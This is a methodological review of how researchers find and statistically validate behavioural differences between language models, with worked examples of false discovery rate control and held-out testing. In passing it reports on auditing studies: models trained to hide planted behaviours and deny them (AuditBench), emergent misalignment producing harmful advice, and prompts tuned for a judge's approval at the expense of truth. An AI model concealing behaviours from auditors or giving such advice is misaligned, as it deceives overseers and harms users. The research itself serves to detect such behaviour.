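The published examples also raise doubts about what a human reader would learn. For one pair of classifiers trained on the donor data, Claude's and GPT-4o's descriptions assign opposite predictions to the two classifiers over overlapping ranges, so at least one description is wrong where the ranges overlap. Gemini's description refers to donors whose last donation was less than about −70 months ago. These numbers are not really months, because Doda and colleagues had rescaled the data. Llama could match them to cases rescaled in the same way, but a person choosing between the classifiers could not use them.

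If a description names a specific word or symbol, researchers can test it without using a model as the reader. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for contexts in existing text where one language model predicts words better than another. They then checked whether eight of these differences carried over to 500 texts that each model wrote freely. Six of the eight strings, including tabs and commas, were significantly more common in the expected model's texts. One of the other two, "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), never appeared, but in a larger set of 5,000 texts it appeared 20 times, always in the expected model's.

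### Report Cards: three measures for longer descriptions

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) evaluated longer descriptions of models from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a card of about ten points on each model's performance in a subject. It read 40 answers in batches of eight and updated the card after each batch. According to one card, a model understood Newton's laws but misidentified pairs of action and reaction forces.

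Yang and colleagues measured specificity with a recognition test. Llama 3.1 405B received two models' cards and their answers to three questions, and had to match each set of answers to the right card. One baseline replaced the cards with a few sample answers from each model. The other assigned the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score in the subject.

| Topic | Cards | Sample answers | Overall scores |
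|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the seven academic subjects tested, the cards beat a single overall score per model by at most 3 percentage points at identifying the answers. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because it used the answer key, while Llama had to judge the answers itself.

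On the two safety topics, sample answers did much better than cards. Yang and colleagues think this is partly because models have recognisable phrases, such as "As an AI language model". When they paraphrased the answers, or removed everything except the chosen option, the cards did best. Removing style makes sense when testing a card about physics, but not when testing most VibeCheck descriptors, because they describe style.

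A card could identify a model by its phrasing and still misrepresent its ability, so Yang and colleagues also measured faithfulness. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of cards and picked the better model. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and calculated a second set of ratings from the models' actual answers. They computed R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. R² was higher for the cards than for sample answers or the models' general Chatbot Arena ratings.

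This measure tests the overall impression a card gives, not its individual claims. A card containing only an exam score would probably do well, and so might one that ranked a model correctly but gave invented reasons.

To assess interpretability, 18 volunteers gave 230 sets of ratings from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The averages were all above 4. But the volunteers saw the model's answer alongside the card, so they did not have to predict it. A language model had also picked out the part of the card relevant to the question, which probably raised the relevance ratings.

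Llama 3.1 70B agreed too little with the volunteers to replace them as a rater. Yang and colleagues gave it the same instructions and grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. Its kappa with the volunteers was 0.14 for relevance, 0.23 for informativeness and 0.06 for clarity. The kappa for clarity is low partly because the clarity ratings varied little. Llama's clarity ratings differed from the volunteers' by only about half a point on average.

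### Rating interest and abstraction

Kempf and colleagues' interestingness ratings are averages of scores from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4, which also rated how abstract each description was. Both scales run from 1 to 5. An interestingness score of 1 means trivial, and 5 means important, surprising and specific enough to act on. An abstraction score of 1 means that the description concerns particular words or punctuation, 3 sentences or paragraphs, and 5 a broad tendency. The raters saw example descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5.

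| Description | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Gemini uses tables to organise information | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Newer Gemini uses more of the symbols that make up tables | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Retrained Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 2.67 | 5.00 |
| Retrained Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that suggest harmful actions | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Retrained Gemma often states false information in confident detail | 4.00 | 4.00 |

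The instructions tell the raters to assume that each description is true, because they see none of the models' answers and could only guess from how plausible it sounds. They would then mark down surprising findings, which are the most useful. Frequency and directional accuracy on held-out data test the truth separately. A false description can still receive a 5, so these ratings should be used only to rank descriptions that have already passed the other tests.

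Kempf and colleagues consider the relative rankings more informative than the scores, but the rankings can also be odd. The plain statement that Qwen gives harmful advice scores well below the one about connecting words. This may be because the instructions reward specific, non-obvious details, but an auditor would need to see both statements.

Kempf and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which narrow descriptions tend to be accurate but seldom apply, while broad ones apply more often but are harder for judges to verify. Tables, for example, were a rarer but more reliable sign of the newer Gemini than headings and distinct sections. The pattern has exceptions, such as the retrained Qwen's shorter answers, which were both common and easy to recognise. "Uses '|' more often" is easy to check but not very informative, while "produces better responses" is too vague to test. Kempf and colleagues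 recommend descriptions that are as abstract as possible while still precise enough to test.

### Matching the test to the purpose

The right test of usefulness depends on what the reader wants to do with the description:

| Purpose | What the description should help predict | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Which model's answers the buyer's own users will prefer on their own prompts | Always picking the more popular model |
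| Auditing a changed model | Which new prompts will bring out changed behaviour, and what the model will do | The same reader without the description, or with a description of another model |
| Explaining preferences | How votes change when only the described trait changes | Votes on rewritten answers that keep the trait the same |

Overall accuracy would be a poor score for an audit, because a reader who predicted that the retrained Qwen model would never give harmful advice would be right on 96.6% of prompts. An auditor needs to know both the share of harmful answers that the description helps a reader foresee and the share of harmless answers that the reader wrongly expects to be harmful.

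## Testing many candidate descriptions on limited data

When researchers test many descriptions and keep the ones with the best scores, those scores usually fall on new data. A measured score reflects both the true difference between two models and chance variation in the sample, and the highest scores tend to be the ones that chance raised the most.

### Why high scores fall

Suppose VibeCheck tests ten candidates in each of three rounds, and none of the 30 reflects a true difference between the models. If each candidate applies to half of the pairs, about seven will still pass the separability cut-off of 0.05 with 278 training pairs, and about one will pass with 839. The seven will have an average absolute score of about 0.07, and the best of the 30 will typically score about 0.10. On new pairs, their scores will average 0.

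Scores for real differences fall too. When a descriptor with a true score of 0.05 passes on 278 pairs, its measured score averages 0.084.

The size of the fall depends on how much the candidates' true scores vary. If those scores follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation τ, and SE is the standard error of a measured score, then:

expected new score = measured score × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

If τ is 0.06, a descriptor that scores 0.12 on 278 pairs should score about 0.08 on new pairs, and one that scores 0.12 on 839 pairs should score about 0.10.

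Yang and Shi (2026) measured a small fall of this kind in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*. They evaluated procedures for getting language models to write hypotheses, and counted how many more of the hypotheses were true than other models had expected. The best result in 19 evaluations, based on eight runs, was a gain of 1.98 per run over simply asking for hypotheses. The same procedure gained 1.77 per run in 24 new runs.

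### What VibeCheck's held-out results support

VibeCheck applies its separability cut-off to training pairs and calculates its average kappa and accuracies on held-out pairs. The later rounds and the choice of the final ten descriptors presumably also use training pairs, although Dunlap and colleagues do not say so.

If the held-out pairs were not used to choose the descriptors, selection has not inflated these figures, and the model-matching accuracy of 80.3% on the full Chatbot Arena data is a fair estimate of how often the list would identify the model in further contests from the same source. Some of the descriptors may still reflect no real difference.

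For example, only seven descriptors passed the cut-off on the science and coding prompts. If VibeCheck had tested 30 candidates that each applied to half of the 346 training pairs, about six would have passed by chance. The list's held-out accuracy of 68.7% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so at least some of the seven must reflect real differences. To find out which, researchers would need a held-out separability score and a confidence interval for each.

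### Controlling the false discovery rate

VibeCheck uses the same cut-off however many candidates it tests, so more are likely to pass by chance as the number tested grows. Accepting every p-value below 0.05 has the same weakness. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests with no real effects, of which about three (60 × 0.05) will look significant. VibeCheck's published lists contain 62 descriptors in total, so about three would have a significant preference coefficient even if none were related to people's preferences.

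The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value cut-off by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0017, which keeps the chance of one or more false findings below 5%. But a descriptor that applies to half of 278 pairs would then need a score of about 0.13 to pass, and many real differences would score lower.

A researcher exploring how two models differ can usually tolerate a few mistakes if most of the list is right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the findings accepted. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for controlling it. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the p-value at rank i with this limit:

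limit = (i / M) × q

M is the number of tests and q is the false discovery rate researchers will tolerate, usually 5%. They find the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accept the description with that p-value and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose five descriptions have these p-values:

| Rank | Description | p-value | Limit | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendlier tone | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
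| 2 | More examples | 0.024 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| 3 | More humour | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| 4 | Fewer caveats | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.056 |
| 5 | Longer sentences | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.300 |

Humour is the last description within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first three, including "more examples", even though that one exceeds its own limit. Four descriptions would pass without correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni.

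The limits come from estimating the share of accepted descriptions that are false findings. If researchers accept every p-value up to 0.028, five tests should produce at most 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 false findings on average, or 4.7% of the three descriptions accepted. Accepting the fourth, with a p-value of 0.045, would raise the estimate to 5 × 0.045 = 0.225 false findings among four, or 5.6%.

The last column gives the same answer using adjusted p-values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) defines a description's adjusted p-value as the smallest value of p × M / i at its rank or any later one. A description passes if this value is at most 0.05.

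The 5% rate is an average over many uses of the procedure, so any one list may contain a larger share of false findings. Descriptions that barely pass are also more likely to be false than those at the top of the list. M must include every description tested, even those the researchers dropped after seeing their scores. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent or that their errors tend to go in the same direction, as errors usually do when descriptions overlap.

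Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares human and model writing on 20 features at a time and corrects each set of 20 separately. The 5% error rate then applies within each set, so publishing only the sets with significant results would bring back the selection problem.

### Testing on new prompts with a blind judge

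*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Quintin Pope and colleagues, applies this correction to descriptions of how a model changed after someone modified it.

The procedure groups prompts by topic. It tests each description on held-out responses, using a judge that is not told which model wrote them. All responses to a given prompt go either to the proposer or to the judge, because otherwise the test could include near-copies of the responses the proposer used to write the description.

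GPT-5 writes one description for each group, and a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge, scoring equal numbers of responses from the two models.

The Mann-Whitney test compares the two sets of scores. If the description did not help the judge, every ordering of the scores would be equally likely, and AUC would average 0.5 with this standard error:

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

Here m and n are the numbers of responses from the two models. The earlier friendliness example had three responses from each model and an AUC of 0.72. With a standard error of 0.25, an AUC at least that high would occur by chance about 19% of the time. With 60 responses from each model, the standard error would be 0.053, and an AUC that high would occur by chance about once in 75,000 tests.

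Pope and colleagues use a one-sided test, which counts only AUCs above 0.5. A description that attributes the behaviour to the wrong model therefore fails, even if it separates the two models well. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the descriptions from one prompt bank.

The full set of p-values is available only at the end of the run, but GPT-5 receives updates during the run about the themes earlier descriptions have covered. Pope and colleagues choose the descriptions for these updates using SAFFRON, a method that controls the false discovery rate when tests arrive one at a time. VibeCheck could use a similar method, since it filters each round before the number of candidates in later rounds is known.

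### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues compared three older open models with modified versions:

- **Reasoning distillation:** a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.
- **Knowledge editing:** a version of Llama 3 8B with ten facts changed directly in its weights.
- **Unlearning:** a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter.

The experiments used three prompt banks. The persona prompts are questions about whether the model would make a given statement about its values or personality. BOLD contains sentence openings from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The counts and AUCs below are averages over three runs, and the AUCs include only accepted descriptions.

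| Change | Prompts | Tested | Accepted | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
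| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

Distillation changed the model most. The distilled version kept to the question more, identified itself as an AI and rejected harmful statements more consistently.

One of the ten knowledge edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone died. On some BOLD prompts, the edited model then described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. Results on a standard test, based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to the persona statements, had changed by only about 0.015 on average.

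The unlearned model more often left BOLD sentences incomplete or gave vague answers. None of the BOLD descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the procedure found a side effect outside the subject the training targeted.

No description was accepted on the persona prompts, which is reassuring about false alarms. If no real differences existed, 135 uncorrected tests would produce about seven false findings, while Benjamini-Hochberg would have at most a 5% chance of producing any. But the models could still behave differently on these prompts, because the test can miss small differences. Even with the 400 responses used for the unlearning tests, if only one of the 135 descriptions is to pass, it needs a measured AUC of about 0.60, so a lone description with a true AUC of 0.55 would pass only about 5% of the time.

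Whether a description passes depends partly on the others tested with it, because the minimum AUC is lower when many pass together. With 108 of 135 accepted, the largest accepted p-value can be at most 108/135 × 0.05 = 0.04. At 120 responses per description, that means an AUC of 0.593, which matches the average minimum Pope and colleagues report. If only one description had a low p-value, it would need an AUC of about 0.68 to pass with the same number of responses.

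An AUC near 0.58, as in the unlearning results, indicates a weak difference even when it is statistically significant. If the judge scored one response from each model, its scores would rank the two in the expected order only about 58% of the time. In a single test with 2,000 responses, even an AUC of about 0.52 would be significant.

Selection probably makes the unlearning results look stronger than they are. When ten of 50 descriptions pass, the minimum AUC needed to pass is about 0.567. If all the descriptions had a true AUC of 0.56, those that happened to pass would average 0.588, the same as the published figure. Part of the drop to 0.551 on other groups of prompts may therefore come from selection rather than the change of topic.

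An accepted description may also be partly false. GPT-5's descriptions often combine several differences in tone and content, and the judge may need only one of them to recognise the model. The result applies only to the exact wording tested. One description of how the distilled model discussed narcissism had an AUC of 0.900, but a shortened version had 0.746. The thematic summaries that Pope and colleagues offer readers have not been tested this way.

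The choice of judge also affects how many descriptions pass, because the false discovery rate accounts for chance errors but not for a judge's systematic mistakes. For the edited model, an average of 29.3 descriptions per prompt bank passed with Qwen as the judge, 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 16.7 with GPT-5-nano. All three judges still found the most differences after distillation and the fewest after unlearning.

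Larger samples would be affordable, since proposing and testing a description cost about nine cents in model fees. On a fixed budget, testing fewer descriptions on more responses each lowers the AUC that a lone description needs to pass. The threshold is about 0.64 with 135 descriptions and 200 responses each, but about 0.59 with 67 descriptions and 400 responses each. However, a shorter list may omit the most important difference.

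### Stability across runs

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of VibeCheck can produce different descriptors. The small samples used for proposals make this likely. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o proposes it only if it appears at least twice in a batch of five. The chance that GPT-4o proposes the trait is then about 8% per batch and 29% over a round of four batches. Two runs would both find it in their first round only about 8% of the time. A trait's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that the models do not differ in that trait.

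Running VibeCheck's proposal step again shows how much the list of descriptors depends on the sample and on randomness in GPT-4o's output. Scoring the original list on new pairs is a separate test of whether its descriptors hold on other data. A descriptor that keeps reappearing still needs testing, because a proposer biased towards certain differences may suggest the same false description every time.

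Pope and colleagues call their method highly reproducible because the choice of run explained only 0.02% of the variation in AUC. The average AUC was 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594 in the three runs. Each run wrote new descriptions, so these figures show that average quality was stable but don't show whether the same findings recurred. The number of descriptions accepted was less stable, averaging 41 with a standard deviation of 12 for the edited model on persona prompts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may amplify such variation, since a few more low p-values also raise the p-value cutoff for the descriptions ranked after them.

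### Choosing candidates before the test

Selecting candidates before measuring their scores does not inflate those scores, and it leaves fewer tests to correct for. For example, a model could draft 30 descriptions and choose ten to test. Yang and Shi's study suggests that this can help, although their hypotheses were about neural network design rather than language model behaviour. They used two benchmarks with complete tables of results, so they could check every hypothesis exactly.

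In the successful procedure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 hypotheses and was then told, in a separate step, to keep ten that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Of the hypotheses it kept, 83% were true, compared with 79% when it was asked for ten directly. The full procedure gained 1.77 true hypotheses beyond other models' expectations, while choosing ten at random from the same drafts gained only about 0.2, so most of the improvement came from the selection step.

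The reason for the improvement is unclear. When Sonnet rated the hypotheses separately, it gave a rating of at least 55% to 27% of those it had kept and 45% of those it had rejected. The gain also depended on a few hypotheses that kept recurring. The 24 runs produced 240 hypotheses, but only 93 were distinct. When Yang and Shi allowed for this repetition, the 90% interval for the gain widened from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. They tested the full procedure with only one model and one benchmark.

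Selecting for a judge's approval had the opposite effect on truth. Yang and Shi had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing hypotheses to raise the ratings that Claude Opus 5.5 gave for novelty and quality. They then used the final instructions with three models. The table shows the five comparisons for which they published these ratings, on a scale from 2 to 20:

| Writer | Benchmark | Rating: direct request | Rating: optimised | True: direct request | True: optimised |
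|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | NAS-Bench-201 | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | NAS-Bench-201 | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | HPOBench | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HPOBench | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HPOBench | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

The optimised instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious, but these were the kinds most likely to be true. This was one set of instructions from one optimisation run, so the size of the loss may not be typical. But a proposer of descriptors could fail in the same way if developers tuned its prompt to raise interestingness ratings. It might avoid plain, accurate descriptions such as "gives shorter answers" in favour of surprising, false ones. To detect this, developers would need to track the share of its descriptions that pass on held-out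 data as the ratings rise.

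## Checking the tests against differences that are already known

A description can pass every test on held-out data and still be wrong about what changed. A high AUC means that a judge could use the description to tell two models' answers apart, which is possible even if only part of the description is true. The tests also cover only descriptions that a proposer has written, so the results will not reveal an important difference that no description mentions. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own evaluation.

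Researchers can study both problems by starting from differences they already know. They can give a model a particular behaviour and check whether the accepted descriptions mention it, or they can use a list of differences that people wrote after reading the same answers.

### Planted personas

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and compared each version with the same model without a persona. For each persona, they instructed the model to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They also instructed it not to mention the role and to speak as if the opinions were its own.

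Each prompt asked whether the model would make a particular statement. The prompts formed 36 groups, one for each persona's topic. To make each persona's test harder, Pope and colleagues counted only the descriptions from the 35 groups on other topics. In the Hinduism test, for example, one prompt was about whether same-sex attraction is natural. The original model said the statement matched current science and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The model with the persona discussed the Vedas, the Puranas and dharma. GPT-5's description for this group included the phrase "through a Hindu-dharma lens". Gemini 2.5 Pro, which decided whether each accepted description named the planted persona, counted this description as a match.

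Pope and colleagues ran the test four times for each persona. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the significance test. In every run, at least one accepted description named the persona, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a description.

The 65% is more informative than the perfect record across runs. If Gemini had only a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a match for each description, a run with 35 descriptions would have an 83% chance of containing at least one false match.

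To check Gemini's decisions, two of the paper's authors independently rated 60 descriptions, half of which Gemini had counted as matches. They agreed with each other on 77% (kappa 0.55), and with Gemini on 83% and 77% (kappa 0.67 and 0.53). Gemini therefore agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but the raters often disagreed about what counts as a match. This was probably harder to judge because some of the personas overlap. For example, one is "interested in becoming popular" and another wants a large following. A stricter test would show the judge all 36 personas and ask it to pick the planted one.

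These disagreements leave the recovery rate quite uncertain. Gemini and a human rater differed on an average of 12 of the 60 descriptions, but the published figures don't show how many of the 12 were false matches. If half were, recovery by the human raters' standard would be about 59% instead of 65%. It would be 39% if all 12 were false matches and 79% if none were.

### Accepted descriptions that miss the planted trait

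About a third of the accepted descriptions did not name the persona, yet they still separated the two models well:

| Accepted descriptions | AUC, same group of prompts | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Named the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Did not name it | 0.90 | 0.82 |

In an ordinary comparison, where the true differences are unknown, a researcher would have no reason to doubt a description with an AUC of 0.90. The highest average AUC for the three modified models in the same paper was only 0.74.

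According to Pope and colleagues, the descriptions that missed the persona usually captured related but less specific traits. The Hinduism example suggests how this can happen. In its description, the original model speaks as a neutral AI, cites science and human-rights norms and affirms LGBTQ rights, while the other model answers from a Hindu perspective. If the description left out the Hindu perspective, it would no longer name the persona, but a judge could still use it to recognise many of the original model's answers.

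The planting method may make such vague descriptions unusually successful. Every persona included an instruction to speak as if the opinions were the model's own, so the description "speaks as a person, not as an AI" might separate the models in all 36 tests. Comparing two personas with each other would remove this difference, because both include the instruction.

The significance test favours descriptions that bundle several differences, because each extra difference gives the judge another clue. Testing the clauses separately would show which ones the judge can use, but would require several times as many tests.

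A higher cut-off would help only partly. The AUCs had standard deviations of 0.03 for descriptions that named the persona and 0.06 for the others. If both sets roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.93 would keep 84% of the descriptions that name the persona and 31% of those that don't. Among the descriptions kept, the share that don't name the persona would fall from 35% to about 17%. But the right cut-off depends on how strongly the planted trait shows, which a researcher studying an unknown difference cannot know.

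The gap between 0.96 and 0.90 may also partly reflect differences between personas. Recovery ranged from 10% of groups for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world. The six personas with recovery below 50% account for about three in ten of the incorrect descriptions. If Gemini expressed those six weakly, even correct descriptions of them would tend to have lower AUCs. Comparing correct and incorrect descriptions of the same persona would avoid this problem.

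Pope and colleagues give two reasons for low recovery. Gemini rarely expressed opposition to LGBTQ rights or immigration, probably because it resists adopting such views. Other personas, such as atheists and supporters of gun rights, were noticeable only when the prompt touched on a relevant subject. They conclude that better prompts would help only with this second group. However, recovery was above 99% when the prompts were about the planted persona's topic, which suggests that the right prompts can bring out even the views Gemini resists.

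### A behaviour found and a behaviour missed

Kempf and colleagues tested their system on two models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset). One was the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The system found the harmful advice with a directional accuracy of 100%, even though the advice had a frequency of only 3.4%.

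The other was the Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. No description mentioned this assumption. The system instead reported that the retrained Gemma gave shorter answers, repeated itself and stated false information in confident detail. Kempf and colleagues consider these real side effects of the training.

Planting a difference lets researchers test whether a system finds that behaviour, but because of the side effects, a description of another difference isn't necessarily false. To estimate how often a system reports false differences, researchers could give it two sets of answers from the same model, so every description it accepted would be wrong.

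When a system misses a planted behaviour, the cause may be the system or the data. To find out which, Kempf and colleagues drew 200 new answers from each model to each of the 57 prompts most likely to bring out the assumption that the user is female. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers made that assumption. At that rate, the original set of 1,000 answers would contain about four examples, and the model without the special training would produce about as many. The harmful advice, by contrast, would appear in about 34 of 1,000 answers. A larger check, with 513 prompts chosen from almost 20,000, also found no significant difference between the two versions of Gemma.

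The system therefore missed the assumption because the prompts did not elicit it. Prompts about clothes or personal safety might have helped, but a better proposer or judge would not have. More answers per prompt might help too. When asked for safety tips for a Morocco travel guide, the retrained Gemma assumed a female reader in 30% of its answers, so a single answer would usually not have shown the assumption.

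### Counting the feature directly

If a description names something visible in the text, a program can count it to provide the known answer. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables in the two Gemini releases' answers and found that the newer release's rate was 13.2 percentage points higher. The judge's verdicts on the description about tables gave a separability score of 0.106, or 10.6 points. The 2.6-point gap between the two results is just within the margin of error, which is about 2.8 points with 500 held-out prompts.

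A count is less conclusive when the description covers more than the feature being counted. The share of answers containing equations in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics, rose by 5.9 points, from 5.2% to 11.1%. A related description had a separability score of 0.108, almost twice that difference. But the description also covered mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting, so the judge was not necessarily wrong. Checking the whole description would require a program that counted all of these features.

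### Differences that people listed

VibeCheck's comparison with human findings uses HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues published the collection in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), with a list of differences between the human and ChatGPT answers. In VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues attribute the list to 200 annotators, but the original paper describes more than 200 pieces of feedback, apparently from the 17 volunteers in an earlier evaluation. Each volunteer browsed at least 100 sets of answers, and Guo and colleagues added their own observations.

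Dunlap and colleagues divide the list into ten differences and count eight as found. Their full table of descriptors gives a less tidy picture than their summary:

| ChatGPT, according to people | Match in the summary | Closest descriptor in the full table |
|---|---|---|
| Gives longer, more detailed answers | Longer, more thorough answers | Response length |
| Is more formal | More formal | Formality and tone |
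| Expresses less emotion | Less emotional engagement | Emotional tone and empathy |
| Gives fewer detailed citations | Fewer references | Citations and references |
| Refuses questions beyond its knowledge | Disclaimers about its advice | Disclaimers about its advice |
| Shows less bias and harmful content | Recommends professional help | Recommends professional help |
| Is objective, not subjective | No personal anecdotes | None |
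| Is well organised | Cohesive answers, clear sentences | "Smoother text flow", under citations |
| Keeps strictly to the question | None | Strictly on topic or adds irrelevant context |
| May invent facts | None | None |

The first four matches are clear. The next two are loose, because a disclaimer accompanies an answer whereas a refusal replaces it, and a model can recommend a doctor and still be biased. Dunlap and colleagues count strict focus on the question as missed, but it looks much like the descriptor about staying on topic. It would match if the verdicts placed people's answers at the irrelevant-context end of that descriptor. The score of eight out of ten therefore depends heavily on who decides what matches. Independent raters could compare the two lists, as in the persona experiment.

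Dunlap and colleagues suspect that VibeCheck missed invented facts and strict focus because a GPT model proposed the descriptors and both are weaknesses of GPT models. A simpler explanation for the invented facts is that a proposer cannot detect a plausible false statement without the correct information. For example, Guo and colleagues report that ChatGPT cites legal provisions that do not exist, and these can look just like real ones. HC3's legal questions are only in its Chinese part, so they would not have been in VibeCheck's data if it used the English part.

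An automated system can sometimes detect invented facts. Kempf and colleagues' system, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its proposer, reported that both fine-tuned models gave false or unsupported information. These models' errors may have been more obvious than ChatGPT's. Giving the proposer reliable reference answers would make subtler errors easier to find.

The human list is also incomplete and imperfectly accurate. Volunteers report what stands out to them, so they may overlook small differences in wording or behaviour that appears in one answer out of a hundred. If VibeCheck found such a difference, a comparison with the list would count it as unsupported. The listed differences can vary by topic. In Guo and colleagues' counts, ChatGPT's English answers were 39% longer than people's overall, but 9% shorter on computing topics, where the human text came from Wikipedia.

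### Whether planted differences are realistic

The planted personas produced strong differences. Their accepted descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with averages of about 0.58 to 0.74 for the modified models in the same paper. Success with these personas is therefore little evidence that the tests would work for weak or rare differences.

To see how rare a persona could be and still be detectable, suppose it appears in a share s of the modified model's answers, and the remaining answers resemble the original model's. A description with an AUC of 0.96 when the persona is always present would then have this AUC:

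AUC = 0.96s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.46s

Pope and colleagues tested each description on 80 responses, so a description would need an AUC of about 0.61 to pass, even if nearly all the others passed. The persona would have to appear in at least 23% of answers to reach that AUC. Harmful advice as rare as Qwen's would be far below that threshold. Researchers could measure this limit directly by planting the same behaviour at several rates and reporting the lowest rate at which the system finds it.

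Recovery also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models. They trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that described the same behaviours, then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses. With the most successful tool, which generates varied passages for the model to continue, the agent found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall rate with this tool was 58%, which implies a rate of about 31% on models trained on conversations.

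The supposedly known answer also needs checking. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model, and used seven of them.

Training a model on a narrow subject can leave unusually strong traces in its internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent identified the training subject more than twice as well when it could see how that activity had changed. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. This evidence comes from the models' internal activity, so it does not establish that planted differences are also easier to find in their answers.

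Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined a public set of 80 models with planted decision rules and found that the models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Such damage gives a proposer real differences to report that are unrelated to the planted behaviour, as happened with Gemma.

Losing general knowledge can also make a model's planted behaviour harder to find. In another set of 19 models, Wang and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. To reduce unintended changes, they recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then blending the trained model with the original.

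Comparing ordinary model releases avoids the problem of artificial training. For example, Gemini's increased use of tables was a natural difference that a program could confirm. But natural differences can serve as known answers only when someone can measure them independently, which is much harder for humour or harmful advice than for tables.
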